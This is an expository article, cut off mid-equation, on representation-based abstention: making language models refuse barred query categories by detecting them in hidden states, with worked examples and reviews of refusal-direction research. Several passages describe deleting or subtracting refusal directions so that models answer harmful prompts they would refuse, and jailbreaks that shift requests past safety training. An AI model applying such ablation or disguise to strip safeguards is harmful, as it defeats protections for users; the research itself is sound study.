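# Representation-based abstention: refusing categories of queries from a language model's internal activations

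## What it means to decline a category of queries

Representation-based abstention is a family of methods for making a large language model decline one category of queries while still answering the rest. The model turns each query into vectors (long lists of numbers) before it produces the first word of an answer. Queries on the same subject tend to produce vectors that lie near one another. The methods identify the region where a subject's vectors lie and make the model refuse queries whose vectors fall inside it.

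Suppose an operator wants a chatbot to decline questions about rivers. The chatbot should also decline questions about the Nile, which is a river, but still answer questions about oceans and about bodies of water in general. Rivers are the target category, the class of queries to decline, and oceans are a neighbouring category, close in meaning but still open to questions. This example comes from the SELECT benchmark, which Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) introduced in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*. The benchmark deliberately uses harmless subjects, which models are not already trained to refuse. Safety training makes models refuse dangerous topics such as weapons or drugs, so a test on those topics would mix the effect of that training with the effect of the abstention method.

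### Reasons for declining

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines it as "the refusal to answer a query". Abstention can be partial, as when a model states that it cannot answer and then offers a guess. The survey classifies ignoring the question or answering a different one as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention.

Wen and colleagues sort the reasons for abstaining into problems with the query, gaps in the model's knowledge, and conflicts with human values. Matched queries from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrate each category. A question about when the film *Casino Royale* came out is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding the year 2006 removes the ambiguity. A question about who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie* is beyond the model's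 knowledge because the novel is invented, while the same question about *Pride and Prejudice* is easy. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock calls for a refusal on safety grounds, unlike a request for help with a weekly meal plan.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) divides uncertainty into six scenarios: questions that have no agreed answer, rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, depend on personal viewpoint, lack a key detail in their context, or have unclear intent. It treats these separately from refusals based on policy, safety or copyright.

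A ban on rivers fits awkwardly into either scheme. The question about rivers is clear, the model knows the answer, and the answer harms no one, but the operator has barred the subject. The nearest heading in the survey is human values, which covers queries that may compromise safety, privacy or fairness. Including barred categories would widen that heading to any subject an operator chooses. The decision to decline does not depend on the model's competence, so a model that knows a great deal about rivers should decline as often as one that knows nothing.

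Declining queries by category is easier in one respect, because a system can decide before it has an answer. In the survey by Wen and colleagues, a system uses three scores between 0 and 1 to decide whether to abstain: the answerability of the query $x$, written $a(x)$; the model's confidence in a candidate answer $y$, written $c(x,y)$; and agreement with human values, which can apply to the query alone, $h(x)$, or to the query and answer together, $h(x,y)$. The system abstains fully if any score is 0, answers if all are 1, and otherwise follows a rule the designer sets. Category membership has the form of $h(x)$, so unlike confidence, it doesn't require a candidate answer.

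### Deny-lists and allow-lists

An operator can use a deny-list to refuse only the queries in a category, as in the rivers case, or an allow-list to refuse every query outside it, which suits a legal assistant or a shop's help desk. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) shows both with the same detector, and the operator switches between them by reversing one comparison sign.

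Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) call the allow-list use "scoping" in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. They start with a set of queries to accept, such as requests to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and a set to reject, such as requests for summaries. They also test the model on kinds of request that appear in neither set, such as a request for a sandwich recipe. This extra test matters because allow-lists and deny-lists are not fully symmetrical. Examples can describe a topic to refuse, such as rivers, fairly well, but no set of examples can cover everything that a model limited to legal advice should refuse.

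Later work uses the same setting. *OffTopicEval*, by Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), defines "operational safety" as the ability to accept queries within an assigned purpose and refuse those outside it. The study used system prompts, the operator's standing instructions to the model, to create 21 single-purpose assistants, and tested them with plainly off-topic exam questions. In English, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 99.5% of the permitted queries but refused only 25.5% of the off-topic ones. Mistral 24B refused 99.9% of the off-topic queries but accepted only 73.1% of the permitted ones. Qwen-3 235B scored about 99% on both. Both rates are needed because a model can score very well on one and much worse on the other. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies the allow-list idea to models that take images as well as text, by changing their internal activations.

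### From a query to a vector

A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds the update to them. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a query of 20 tokens produces 640 hidden states. A detector needs to reduce these to a form it can compare across queries of different lengths.

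Researchers usually pick one layer, or a few, and then choose how to read the tokens. In the models at issue a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's hidden state can therefore reflect the entire query, and Itai and colleagues read that one alone. Lee and colleagues instead average the hidden states of all the tokens when they build a detector for a category:

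$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $h_t$ the hidden state of token $t$. Yunis and colleagues average as well, but drop the first token, whose hidden state is so large that it would distort the result.

Each way of reducing the tokens' activations to a single vector loses information. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that averaging keeps a signal that runs through the whole text but dilutes one that only a few tokens carry. Taking the largest value in each coordinate brings out such a signal but is sensitive to outliers. In that paper's tests on sentences about environmental, social and governance matters, the last token worked best for the environmental sentences and the largest values worked best for the other two categories. The last token's hidden state compresses the text before it, and *What LLM Forecasters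 Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that combining positions recovers information that no single position retains. No method has proved best in general. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tries both the last token and the average at every layer and keeps whichever works better.

### Directions and thresholds

Average the hidden states of a set of river questions, do the same for a set of other questions, and the result is two points, or centroids. The arrow from one to the other is a direction:

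$$r = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

where $\mu_{+}$ is the centroid of the river questions and $\mu_{-}$ that of the others. Dividing $r$ by its own length gives $\hat r$, an arrow of length 1. The projection of a new hidden state $h$ onto the direction is the dot product $h \cdot \hat r$, which measures how far $h$ lies along the arrow. A threshold $\theta$ turns that measurement into a decision: the query counts as a river question if $h \cdot \hat r > \theta$.

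In a two-dimensional example, let the river centroid be (4, 3) and the other centroid be (1, −1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). The centroids project to 4.8 and −0.2, so a threshold halfway between them is 2.3. A query at (3, 2) projects to 3.4 and counts as a river question, while one at (2, 0) projects to 1.2 and does not. Raising the threshold makes the system decline fewer queries, including fewer of the river questions it should decline.

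Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the length of $h$, so it depends only on the angle between $h$ and $\hat r$. It runs from −1 for opposite arrows through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for arrows that point the same way. The query at (3, 2) has a cosine of 0.94 with $\hat r$, and so would a query at (6, 4), although its projection is twice as large. A detector can also work without $\hat r$. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes one that takes the cosine between a query and each of the two centroids and subtracts one from the other. The probes in that comparison are small classifiers that researchers fit to hidden states while the model stays fixed. If a probe is just a dot product with a vector of weights, as in the simplest design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), averaging the tokens and then scoring them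 gives the same result as scoring each token and then averaging.

A difference of two means picks up every difference between the two sets of queries. If the river questions are longer than the others, the direction measures length as well as rivers. Itai and colleagues guarded against this by filling the same sentence template in two ways, as in the *Casino Royale* pair. They tested their directions by activation steering, adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model writes. Directions from the matched pairs changed the rate of abstention more than directions from unrelated datasets did.

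### What the different reasons share

Cosine similarity can help test whether ignorance, ambiguity and harm lead to refusal by the same internal route. In Qwen3-4B, a model with hidden states of 2,560 numbers, Itai and colleagues found cosines of 0.19 between the directions for missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. All three exceed the magnitude of about 0.02 that is typical for two random directions in a space that large. The overlap also affected the model's answers. When the researchers subtracted the harm direction, the model stopped expressing doubt about a question on a film character it could not recall and supplied an invented actress.

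*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger overlap, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 between knowledge-based and safety-based refusal in six models. Son and colleagues matched the topic and format of queries across the two types and reported the layer where agreement peaks, while Itai and colleagues used separate datasets and the layers where steering worked best. These differences probably account for part of the gap. Son and colleagues also found that the two types separate sharply only in the last layers, and concluded that the model first determines that it will refuse and then determines the grounds.

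*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) widened the comparison to eleven kinds of refusal. The cosines between their directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. However, most of the directions start from the same pool of benign queries, which by itself raises their cosines, just as two sides of an equilateral triangle that meet at a corner have a cosine of 0.5. The steering result is more informative, because adding any of the eleven directions raised refusals of harmful and benign queries together, in much the same proportion.

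An activation direction that produces refusals is a poor guide to which queries should be refused. A system that declines only questions about rivers therefore needs a separate detector for rivers and a rule, called the gate, that applies the refusal when the detector's score crosses a threshold.

### Counting successes and mistakes

Vasisht and colleagues measure a ban with three shares, and a small invented test of the rivers ban shows how they work.

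| Questions about | Asked | Declined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 30 | 27 | Abstention rate 90% |
| Particular rivers, such as the Nile | 50 | 35 | Generalisation to subcategories 70% |
| Oceans and bodies of water in general | 60 | 9 | Specificity 85% |

The abstention rate is the share of queries in the target category that the model declines. Generalisation to subcategories is the same share measured on narrower cases of the category. Specificity is the share of neighbouring queries that the model still answers, here 51 of 60. The nine ocean questions it wrongly declines are false positives, so the false-positive rate on neighbours, which is one minus the specificity, is 15%. Under an allow-list, a false positive is a permitted query that the model declines.

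Even with a specificity of 85%, most of a model's refusals can be mistakes. If users ask 100 river questions and 1,000 neighbouring ones, this model declines 90 queries correctly and 150 by mistake.

Papers name their measures differently. Wen and colleagues use "abstention rate" for the share of all queries that a model declines, whether or not it should, and Kirichenko and colleagues use "recall" for the share of queries needing abstention on which the model abstains. The counts also depend on how refusals are detected. Vasisht and colleagues look for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and check length to catch answers that begin with a refusal and then comply. Their detection method agreed with human labels on 93.8% of 934 responses, so differences of a percentage point or two between abstention methods mean little.

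All of these shares change with the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive, here a river question, scores above a randomly chosen negative. If three river questions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two ocean questions score 0.5 and 0.2, the river question scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends heavily on the choice of negatives, since cookery questions are easier to tell from river questions than ocean questions are.

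### Output-based abstention

A system can also use output-based abstention, deciding whether to decline from what the model produces. Wen and colleagues describe several forms. The system may withhold an answer if the model gave its tokens low probabilities, or if the model reports low confidence when asked. It may draw several answers to the same query and abstain when they disagree. It may also have the model, or a second model, judge whether the finished answer is acceptable. Token probabilities, stated confidence and disagreement between answers mainly help assess whether an answer is correct. A model can be confident about the length of the Nile, so a system meant to decline questions about rivers would normally need a judge that checks the answer's subject.

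## What hidden states reveal about a query's category

A detector for a barred subject works only if a query's hidden states carry information about its category. They do, although most of the direct evidence concerns kinds of harmful request rather than everyday subjects such as rivers. A model that represents a category clearly can still answer the query instead of refusing it.

### Ten kinds of harm in one vector

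*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses a different problem: models refuse less reliably when an operator raises the temperature, a setting that makes their choice of words more random. As a side analysis, Howard and colleagues tested whether a single hidden state separates kinds of harmful request. They used Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and Aegis 2.0, a public dataset that sorts prompts by type of harm. They read the last token of each prompt and fitted a linear score for each of ten categories:

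$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

Here $w_c$ is a vector of weights for category $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant. The researchers fitted the scores on 10,583 harmful prompts using ridge regression, which penalises large weights so that the scores depend less on chance features of the training prompts. They used 592 more to choose the layer and the size of the penalty, and tested on another 982.

Layer 22 did best on the prompts used for choosing. On the test prompts its AUROC averaged 0.937 over the ten categories, while the same procedure with shuffled labels scored 0.497, which is guessing. Five of the ten categories show the range:

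| Category | Share of test prompts | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.6% | 0.972 | 0.930 |
| Criminal planning or confessions | 50.9% | 0.961 | 0.962 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 3.9% | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 6.3% | 0.918 | 0.700 |
| Harassment | 15.4% | 0.889 | 0.639 |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that belong to the category, and the last column summarises it over all thresholds. Random guessing would score about the same as the category's share of all prompts. The harassment score is far better than that, but flags for harassment would be wrong much more often than flags for suicide and self-harm. Overlap between categories may be part of the difficulty, since the test prompts carry about one and a half of these labels each on average.

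Because every prompt was harmful, a high AUROC required distinguishing one kind of harm from another, not just detecting harm in general. But the prompts included no harmless questions on related topics, such as the history of the rifle, so the AUROC of 0.918 for weapons does not measure how often a weapons detector would block such questions.

Much of the information is already present at layer 0, the first of 28, where the average AUROC was 0.903. The last token of a chat prompt belongs to a fixed template and is the same for every query, so anything it carries about the subject must come from earlier tokens through attention, the step that moves information between tokens. A single layer can do little more than gather the words of the prompt, which suggests that vocabulary accounts for a good part of the signal. Shuffled labels only control for chance. A comparison with a simple word filter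 would show how much vocabulary contributes, and the filter might do nearly as well on prompts full of telltale words.

### Form before subject

In *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, Du (2026) measured distances between hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B instead of training a classifier on labelled categories. For each prompt, Du averaged the last layer's hidden states over all tokens and subtracted the mean across all prompts in the run. Mathematical questions, factual questions and questions about Python code formed separate clusters in all three models. Du concluded that the geometry mainly encodes the form of the task.

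A group of unanswerable questions gives this conclusion some support. In Llama and Qwen, the centroid of that group pointed in a somewhat similar direction to the centroid of ordinary factual questions, with cosines of 0.41 and 0.58. So the questions grouped with others of similar form, even though the models could answer one set and not the other. The centroids for facts and mathematics pointed in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.84, although Du describes them as nearly orthogonal. Some of this opposition comes from subtracting the overall mean, which forces the groups to balance around zero.

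The form of a query can also move its hidden state closer to a category other than its subject. Du wrote 50 mathematical questions and changed one element in each to make it unanswerable. For example, a question about the next prime after 29 became one about the next prime after the largest prime. In all three models, 19 of the 50 altered questions were nearer to the factual centroid than to the mathematical one. A system that used the nearest centroid to refuse mathematical queries would let those 19 through, although a question about the largest prime is still mathematical.

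The experiment does not completely isolate form. Arithmetic, capital cities and Python differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in form, and any of these differences could produce the clusters. A cleaner test would hold the form constant while changing the subject, then do the reverse.

Du's clusters are still compatible with the high scores for kinds of harm. A distance adds up the differences in every dimension, so it mostly reflects whatever varies most between queries. A fitted classifier can put its weight on the few dimensions that track the subject and ignore the rest. It can therefore find the subject easily even when the subject contributes little to the distance between two queries.

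The choice of examples is therefore very important for a detector meant to track a subject. Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates. The first represents form and is 4 for a factual question and 0 for a request for a poem. The second represents subject and is 1 for rivers and 0 for anything else. An operator compares factual questions about rivers, at (4, 1), with requests for poems about other subjects, at (0, 0). The difference between the two means is (4, 1), which is mostly form.

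The dot product with (4, 1) is 17 for the river questions and 0 for the poems, so a threshold halfway between them is 8.5. The system then wrongly declines a factual question about oceans, which lies at (4, 0) and scores 16, and wrongly answers a request for a poem about rivers, which lies at (0, 1) and scores 1. If the operator had compared the river questions with factual questions about other subjects instead of poems, the difference would have been (0, 1). With a threshold of 0.5, the system would then answer the ocean question and decline the river poem.

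The better comparison set doesn't help a detector that only measures distance from the river centroid, because the ocean question is closer to that centroid (distance 1) than the river poem is (distance 4). Examples of the target category should therefore take many forms, and the examples of queries to answer should take the same forms. Benign requests that models refuse by mistake also cluster by task, so a poor choice of examples can lead to false positives.

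### Harmfulness and refusal at two tokens

The hidden state that encodes the category of harm in Qwen2.5-7B also strongly indicates whether the model will refuse. Howard and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, to predict refusals from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Its AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996 in seven models of up to 27 billion parameters. These figures are probably slightly too high, because they come from the same 500 prompts that the researchers used to choose the layer.

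Refusal rates suggest that such a classifier does more than detect harm, even though models refuse harmful prompts far more often than benign ones. On similar prompts, Qwen2.5-7B refused 75.6% of the harmful ones and answered 94% of the benign ones. At those rates, knowing only which prompts were harmful would be enough to predict refusal with an AUROC of about 0.86. The classifier reached 0.993 for this model, so the hidden state must also carry information about which harmful prompts the model will answer.

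Researchers separated harmfulness from refusal in chat models by comparing hidden states at two tokens, the last token of the user's text and the last token of the chat template around it. The template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text. They chose this comparison because removing those fixed tokens makes the models refuse harmful requests much less often, which suggests that refusal partly forms at those tokens.

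The informative cases are the harmful requests that the models answered and the harmless ones that they refused. At the last token of the user's text, these requests clustered by harmfulness. A harmful request that the model went on to answer lay among the other harmful ones, so the hidden state encoded its harmfulness even though the model complied. At the end of the template, the requests clustered by whether the model answered or refused, so the same request lay among harmless requests that the model had answered.

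The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier token and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either to the hidden states made models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two directions, they followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Models normally reply "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

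The first of these results is the stronger evidence, because a harmfulness direction that only triggered refusals should not make a model affirm that a harmless request is dangerous. The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret. The model's assessment may have stayed the same, but "No" also appears in refusals, so a direction that promotes refusal words would produce the same reply.

Harmfulness directions varied more across types of risk than refusal directions did, so recognition of harm seems to be more specific than refusal. Recognition can also survive a disguise that stops the model from refusing. In Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness clusters correctly classified 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate moderation model.

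### Answering despite the signal

Unanswerable questions show the same gap between what a model represents and what it does. On SelfAware, a dataset of 3,369 questions, a linear probe at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 97.4%. The model itself abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its behaviour did not follow the distinction.

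The unanswerable questions that the model answered lay slightly further towards the unanswerable side, on average, than those it declined, so a weak signal doesn't explain why it answered them. Probes for correct abstention reached at most 74.1% balanced accuracy, far below probes for answerability.

The size of this gap may not be reliable. The answerable questions came from existing quiz datasets, while the unanswerable ones were assembled separately for SelfAware. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise a question's source or style, which is the same problem with form as before. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and a human check covered only 15 of its labels. The experiment also changed nothing inside the model, so it cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

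Du found a similar mismatch by comparing models. Two of the altered questions, one about the prime after the largest prime and one about the value of π for a square, lay unusually far from the answerable centroid in both Llama and Qwen, but Qwen refused both while Llama answered them. Across 20 such questions, Qwen refused seven and Llama five, and each model invented an answer to ten.

Du suggests that the models share the geometry and that post-training determines how each one responds. That is plausible, but the study did not compare the same model before and after post-training. One person labelled the responses, and a difference of two refusals in 20 is small. The individual examples are more persuasive than the totals because they show that a query's internal representation can be unusual in two models when only one of them refuses the query.

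If an operator bans questions about rivers, a gap between representing those questions distinctly and refusing them is expected. A model not trained to avoid rivers can have a distinct region for river questions in its hidden states and no tendency to decline them. Improving the detector won't change that, because the operator still has to connect the region to a refusal.

### Eleven directions with one main effect

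Researchers can also start with different kinds of refusal and test whether they use the same directions. Joad and colleagues used public datasets to build their eleven directions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The kinds of request included hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, tasks beyond the model's abilities, questions with missing information, and questions that treat the model as if it had a body. Each direction came from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 that did not.

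They tested steering on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. With strong steering, every direction made Gemma refuse 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the benign ones. Overall accuracy stayed near 50%.

The directions could hardly have looked different at those strengths, because a model that refuses everything shows no difference between them. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering. The directions for missing information and for requests outside the model's abilities took effect a little more slowly, but mistaken refusals rose as fast as correct ones. One clear exception at the reported strength was Qwen's direction for incomplete requests, which produced refusal rates of 50% and 47%, almost no change.

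The choice of direction affected the wording more. Directions from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it is not human. Directions from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion, and directions from safety datasets made it warn about harm or illegality.

Joad and colleagues looked for a cause using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. A small set of features recurred across all eleven kinds of refusal, while others, such as one for legal disclaimers, appeared with only one or a few kinds. This would explain why different directions can have the same main effect while changing the style of the answer.

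The researchers also deleted the component of the hidden states along one direction and counted how many refusals of harmful prompts became answers. Deleting the general safety direction turned 12.5% of refusals into answers in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. Deleting a direction built from a mixture of all eleven kinds did so for 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. This suggests that the kinds share a component that their separate directions capture only partly.

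The paper also describes tests by category, in which deleting the safety direction made safety refusals collapse but left 30% to 50% of refusals on other grounds. This is hard to reconcile with the low figures for the same direction in the pooled test. The only conclusion both results support is that the safety direction alone does not account for every refusal.

Joad and colleagues took their measurements at the token just before the answer to capture the model's commitment to a response. They acknowledge that harm-related information may appear earlier, at the end of the user's text. Their experiments therefore provide more evidence about how refusals resemble one another at the point of answering than about how the model detects the reasons for refusing.

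### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm

Itai and colleagues computed each of their three abstention directions from 64 matched pairs and tested it on 128 others. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B and reported a smaller set of results for Llama 3.2 3B. Steering worked best in the middle layers, and random directions of the same size had no consistent effect. One test question was when "the bill" about the Pledge of Allegiance was introduced. The model gave a confident wrong answer without steering, but asked which bill the user meant when the ambiguity direction was added.

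Steering with one direction also affected the other kinds of abstention, but unevenly. The ambiguity direction changed abstention for missing knowledge but not refusals of harmful requests, while the knowledge and harm directions each changed both other kinds. These cross-effects should be more even if a single mechanism produced all three kinds of abstention, and should not occur if the three mechanisms were separate.

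Itai and colleagues also measured how well the hidden states of the paired queries separated, using the Fisher discriminant ratio, which compares the gap between two groups with the spread inside each. The ratio peaked at 2.65 for harmful versus harmless requests and at 1.15 for invented versus real entities. For ambiguous versus clear questions, it did not rise notably in the middle layers. Adding the ambiguity direction still made the model treat questions as ambiguous, so a direction can control a kind of abstention without separating the relevant queries well.

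In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan reports the opposite combination. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe separated questions the model lacked the knowledge to answer from ones it could answer, with 1.00 accuracy on new examples. Yet deleting the corresponding direction only weakly affected abstention. Designers therefore cannot assume that the best direction for detecting a category is also the best one for producing a refusal.

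Itai and colleagues tested only two small models, using only English queries. Their test pairs came from the same procedure as the pairs that produced the directions. The effects might shrink on queries that real users write.

### Whether one mechanism serves every category

The strongest evidence for separate mechanisms comes from Aaliyan, who compared safety refusals with abstention for lack of knowledge. The cosine between the directions for the two behaviors averaged 0.049 across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and never exceeded 0.183. In the most effective setting, deleting the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%. Abstention for lack of knowledge should also have fallen if it depended on that direction, but it went from 82% to 88%, a change within the range of chance.

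Brief checks on two other models also found low cosines, −0.039 in Qwen3-8B and 0.123 in Gemma 2 9B. The full deletion experiment covers only Llama, though, and the 16% comes from the setting that weakened safety refusals most. The experiment shows that one kind of refusal can be weakened without weakening the other as much, but it doesn't rule out some overlap between them.

Itai and colleagues, by contrast, found that subtracting the harm direction weakened abstention for missing knowledge. The two operations are different. Deletion removes what a hidden state contains along a direction, while subtraction moves every state by the same amount:

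$$h_{\text{del}} = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r \qquad\qquad h_{\text{sub}} = h - 16\,\hat r$$

Suppose a question about an invented novel has a component of 0.5 along the harm direction. Deletion changes the hidden state by only 0.5, while subtraction changes it by 16 and leaves a component of −15.5. A change this large might make a model answer more readily in general, even if its abstention never depended on the harm direction. The difference between deletion and subtraction could therefore explain why the two studies disagree, although their models and data also differ.

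Son and colleagues provide the best evidence for a common mechanism. They found high cosines between their two directions, and they also trained probes on one type of refusal and tested them on the other. Probes trained to separate refused safety queries from matched harmless ones also separated unanswerable from answerable questions with 80% to 86% accuracy. Probes trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on the safety queries, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Safety refusals therefore seem to contain a signal that knowledge refusals share, while the knowledge probes seem to rely more on features specific to knowledge refusals.

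Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common one, which sounds like further evidence. It follows directly from the cosines. They defined the common direction as the line midway between the two, and for unit vectors with cosine $c$ the projection onto that line is always

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

A cosine of 0.70 gives 0.92, and one of 0.79 gives 0.95. Two perpendicular directions, with nothing in common, would still give 0.71.

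The selection of prompts matters more. Son and colleagues began with 269 sets of four matched queries and kept the 213 in which all six models refused the two queries that called for refusal and answered the two controls. Three of the six models had also received extra training in both kinds of refusal. Filtering the sets this way allows a clean comparison of successful refusals, but it removes every case in which a model recognises grounds for refusal and answers anyway. Recognition and refusal therefore always occur together in the data, and the common direction could represent either or both.

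Models may have a general mechanism for refusing that the different categories feed into. The transfer between probes, the shared features in the autoencoders and the similar effects of eleven directions all fit this explanation. Alternatively, each kind of refusal may have its own mechanism, and strong steering may merely push the model towards a familiar type of output whatever the original cause. This explanation fits better with the low cosine similarities and the finding that knowledge abstention survives deletion.

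The evidence suggests that models recognise different grounds for refusal in partly separate ways, but that the later steps that produce a refusal overlap. The overlap is large enough that one direction can make a model refuse almost anything, though there is no good evidence that every refusal passes through that direction. Studies that compare kinds of refusal cover models of up to about 9 billion parameters, and larger models may separate the steps more or less clearly.

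None of these studies included a harmless subject that an operator had barred. Their results suggest that once a detector had found a question about rivers, a vector built from ordinary safety refusals would also make the model decline it. But the model might give the wrong reason, such as warning about harm or illegality when asked about the Nile. An operator who wants the chatbot to say plainly that rivers are outside its remit would do better to build the refusal vector from replies of that kind.

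## How the boundary of a refused category is drawn

A detector for river questions has to place every query a user might send on one side of a boundary, including queries unlike any that the operator collected as examples. The examples leave a lot of freedom in where the boundary runs. Two detectors built from the same river questions can disagree about a new query simply because one draws a sphere around the questions and the other uses a flat surface to separate them from everything else. Researchers have mostly used five shapes:

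| Region | The system declines the query if | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space | $w \cdot h > \theta$ | Target category and other queries |
| Sphere | $\lVert h-\mu\rVert \le r$ | Target category only |
| Ellipsoid | $\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)} \le r$ | Target category only, but many more of them |
| Nearest neighbours | $\dfrac{\sum_{i\in N_k} y_i/d_i}{\sum_{i\in N_k} 1/d_i} > \theta$ | A stored set from the target category and other queries |
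| Outside of a convex polytope | $\varphi_k\cdot h > \xi_k$ for at least one $k$ | Target category and other queries |

Here $h$ is the query's hidden state, $w$ a vector of weights and $\mu$ the centroid of the target category. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. For nearest neighbours, $N_k$ is the set of the $k$ stored examples closest to the query, $d_i$ is the distance to example $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that example belongs to the target category and 0 otherwise. Each pair $\varphi_k$, $\xi_k$ defines one face of the polytope.

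### Two queries near the edge

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates. River questions form a long, thin cluster with its centroid at (4, 0) and a standard deviation of 2 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second. Query A is at (7, 0) and query B is at (4, 1.5).

Point A is 3 units from the centroid in a direction where the spread is 2, and point B is 1.5 units away in a direction where the spread is 0.5. A sphere of radius 2 around the centroid therefore contains B but not A. The Mahalanobis distance divides each difference by the spread in that direction, which gives 3/2 = 1.5 for A and 1.5/0.5 = 3 for B, so an ellipsoid of Mahalanobis radius 2 contains A but not B. A half-space of all points with a first coordinate above 2 contains both.

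A is probably a river question, because river questions vary a lot in that direction. B is harder to judge because it might be an ocean question, or a river question in a form missing from the examples, such as a request for a poem. Each boundary shape reflects a different assumption about queries like B.

### Flat boundaries

A linear probe defines the refused category as a half-space of the activation space. The probe's direction and threshold can be computed from the difference of two means, ridge regression or logistic regression, and the results generally differ between methods.

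*Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) uses logistic regression to fit a boundary between harmful and benign requests. The researchers first reduced the last token's hidden state in the final layer to the two directions of greatest variation. Jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training, moved requests away from the harmful side, and an added instruction to judge the request moved them back towards it. A fixed boundary can therefore miss disguised requests even if it perfectly separates undisguised harmful requests from benign ones.

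Flat boundaries also fit their examples too easily. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat surface can separate almost any 4,097 points, whatever their labels. A probe fitted without a penalty to 300 river questions and 300 others can therefore match all 600 labels even if they were assigned at random. Testing it on new questions is the only way to tell whether it has learned to recognise questions about rivers.

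Another weakness is that a half-space extends indefinitely on one side of its boundary. In the example, a query at (50, 40) is nothing like a river question but lies deep inside the half-space, so the system would decline it with more confidence than it would a question at the river centroid.

### Distance from a centroid

A spherical boundary encloses a limited region and can be drawn from examples of the target category alone. But it weights all directions equally, so a query's form can affect whether it is refused more than its subject does, as in Du's experiments. An ellipsoid corrects for this by measuring distance in each direction relative to the cluster's spread in that direction.

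Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, measured the benefit on harmful prompts. They computed one centroid for safe prompts and one for harmful prompts from last-token hidden states, then classified each new prompt by comparing its distances to the two centroids. The table gives the average F1 score over eight datasets. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of harmful prompts caught.

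| Distance and layers used | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, last layer | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
| Euclidean, several layers | 83.7 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 79.0 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |

At the last layer the Mahalanobis distance adds 6 to 10 points. However, the boundary in these tests is not an ellipsoid. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used one covariance matrix for both classes, and in that case the difference between the two squared distances is

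$$d^2(h,\mu_0)-d^2(h,\mu_1)=2(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}h+\text{constant}$$

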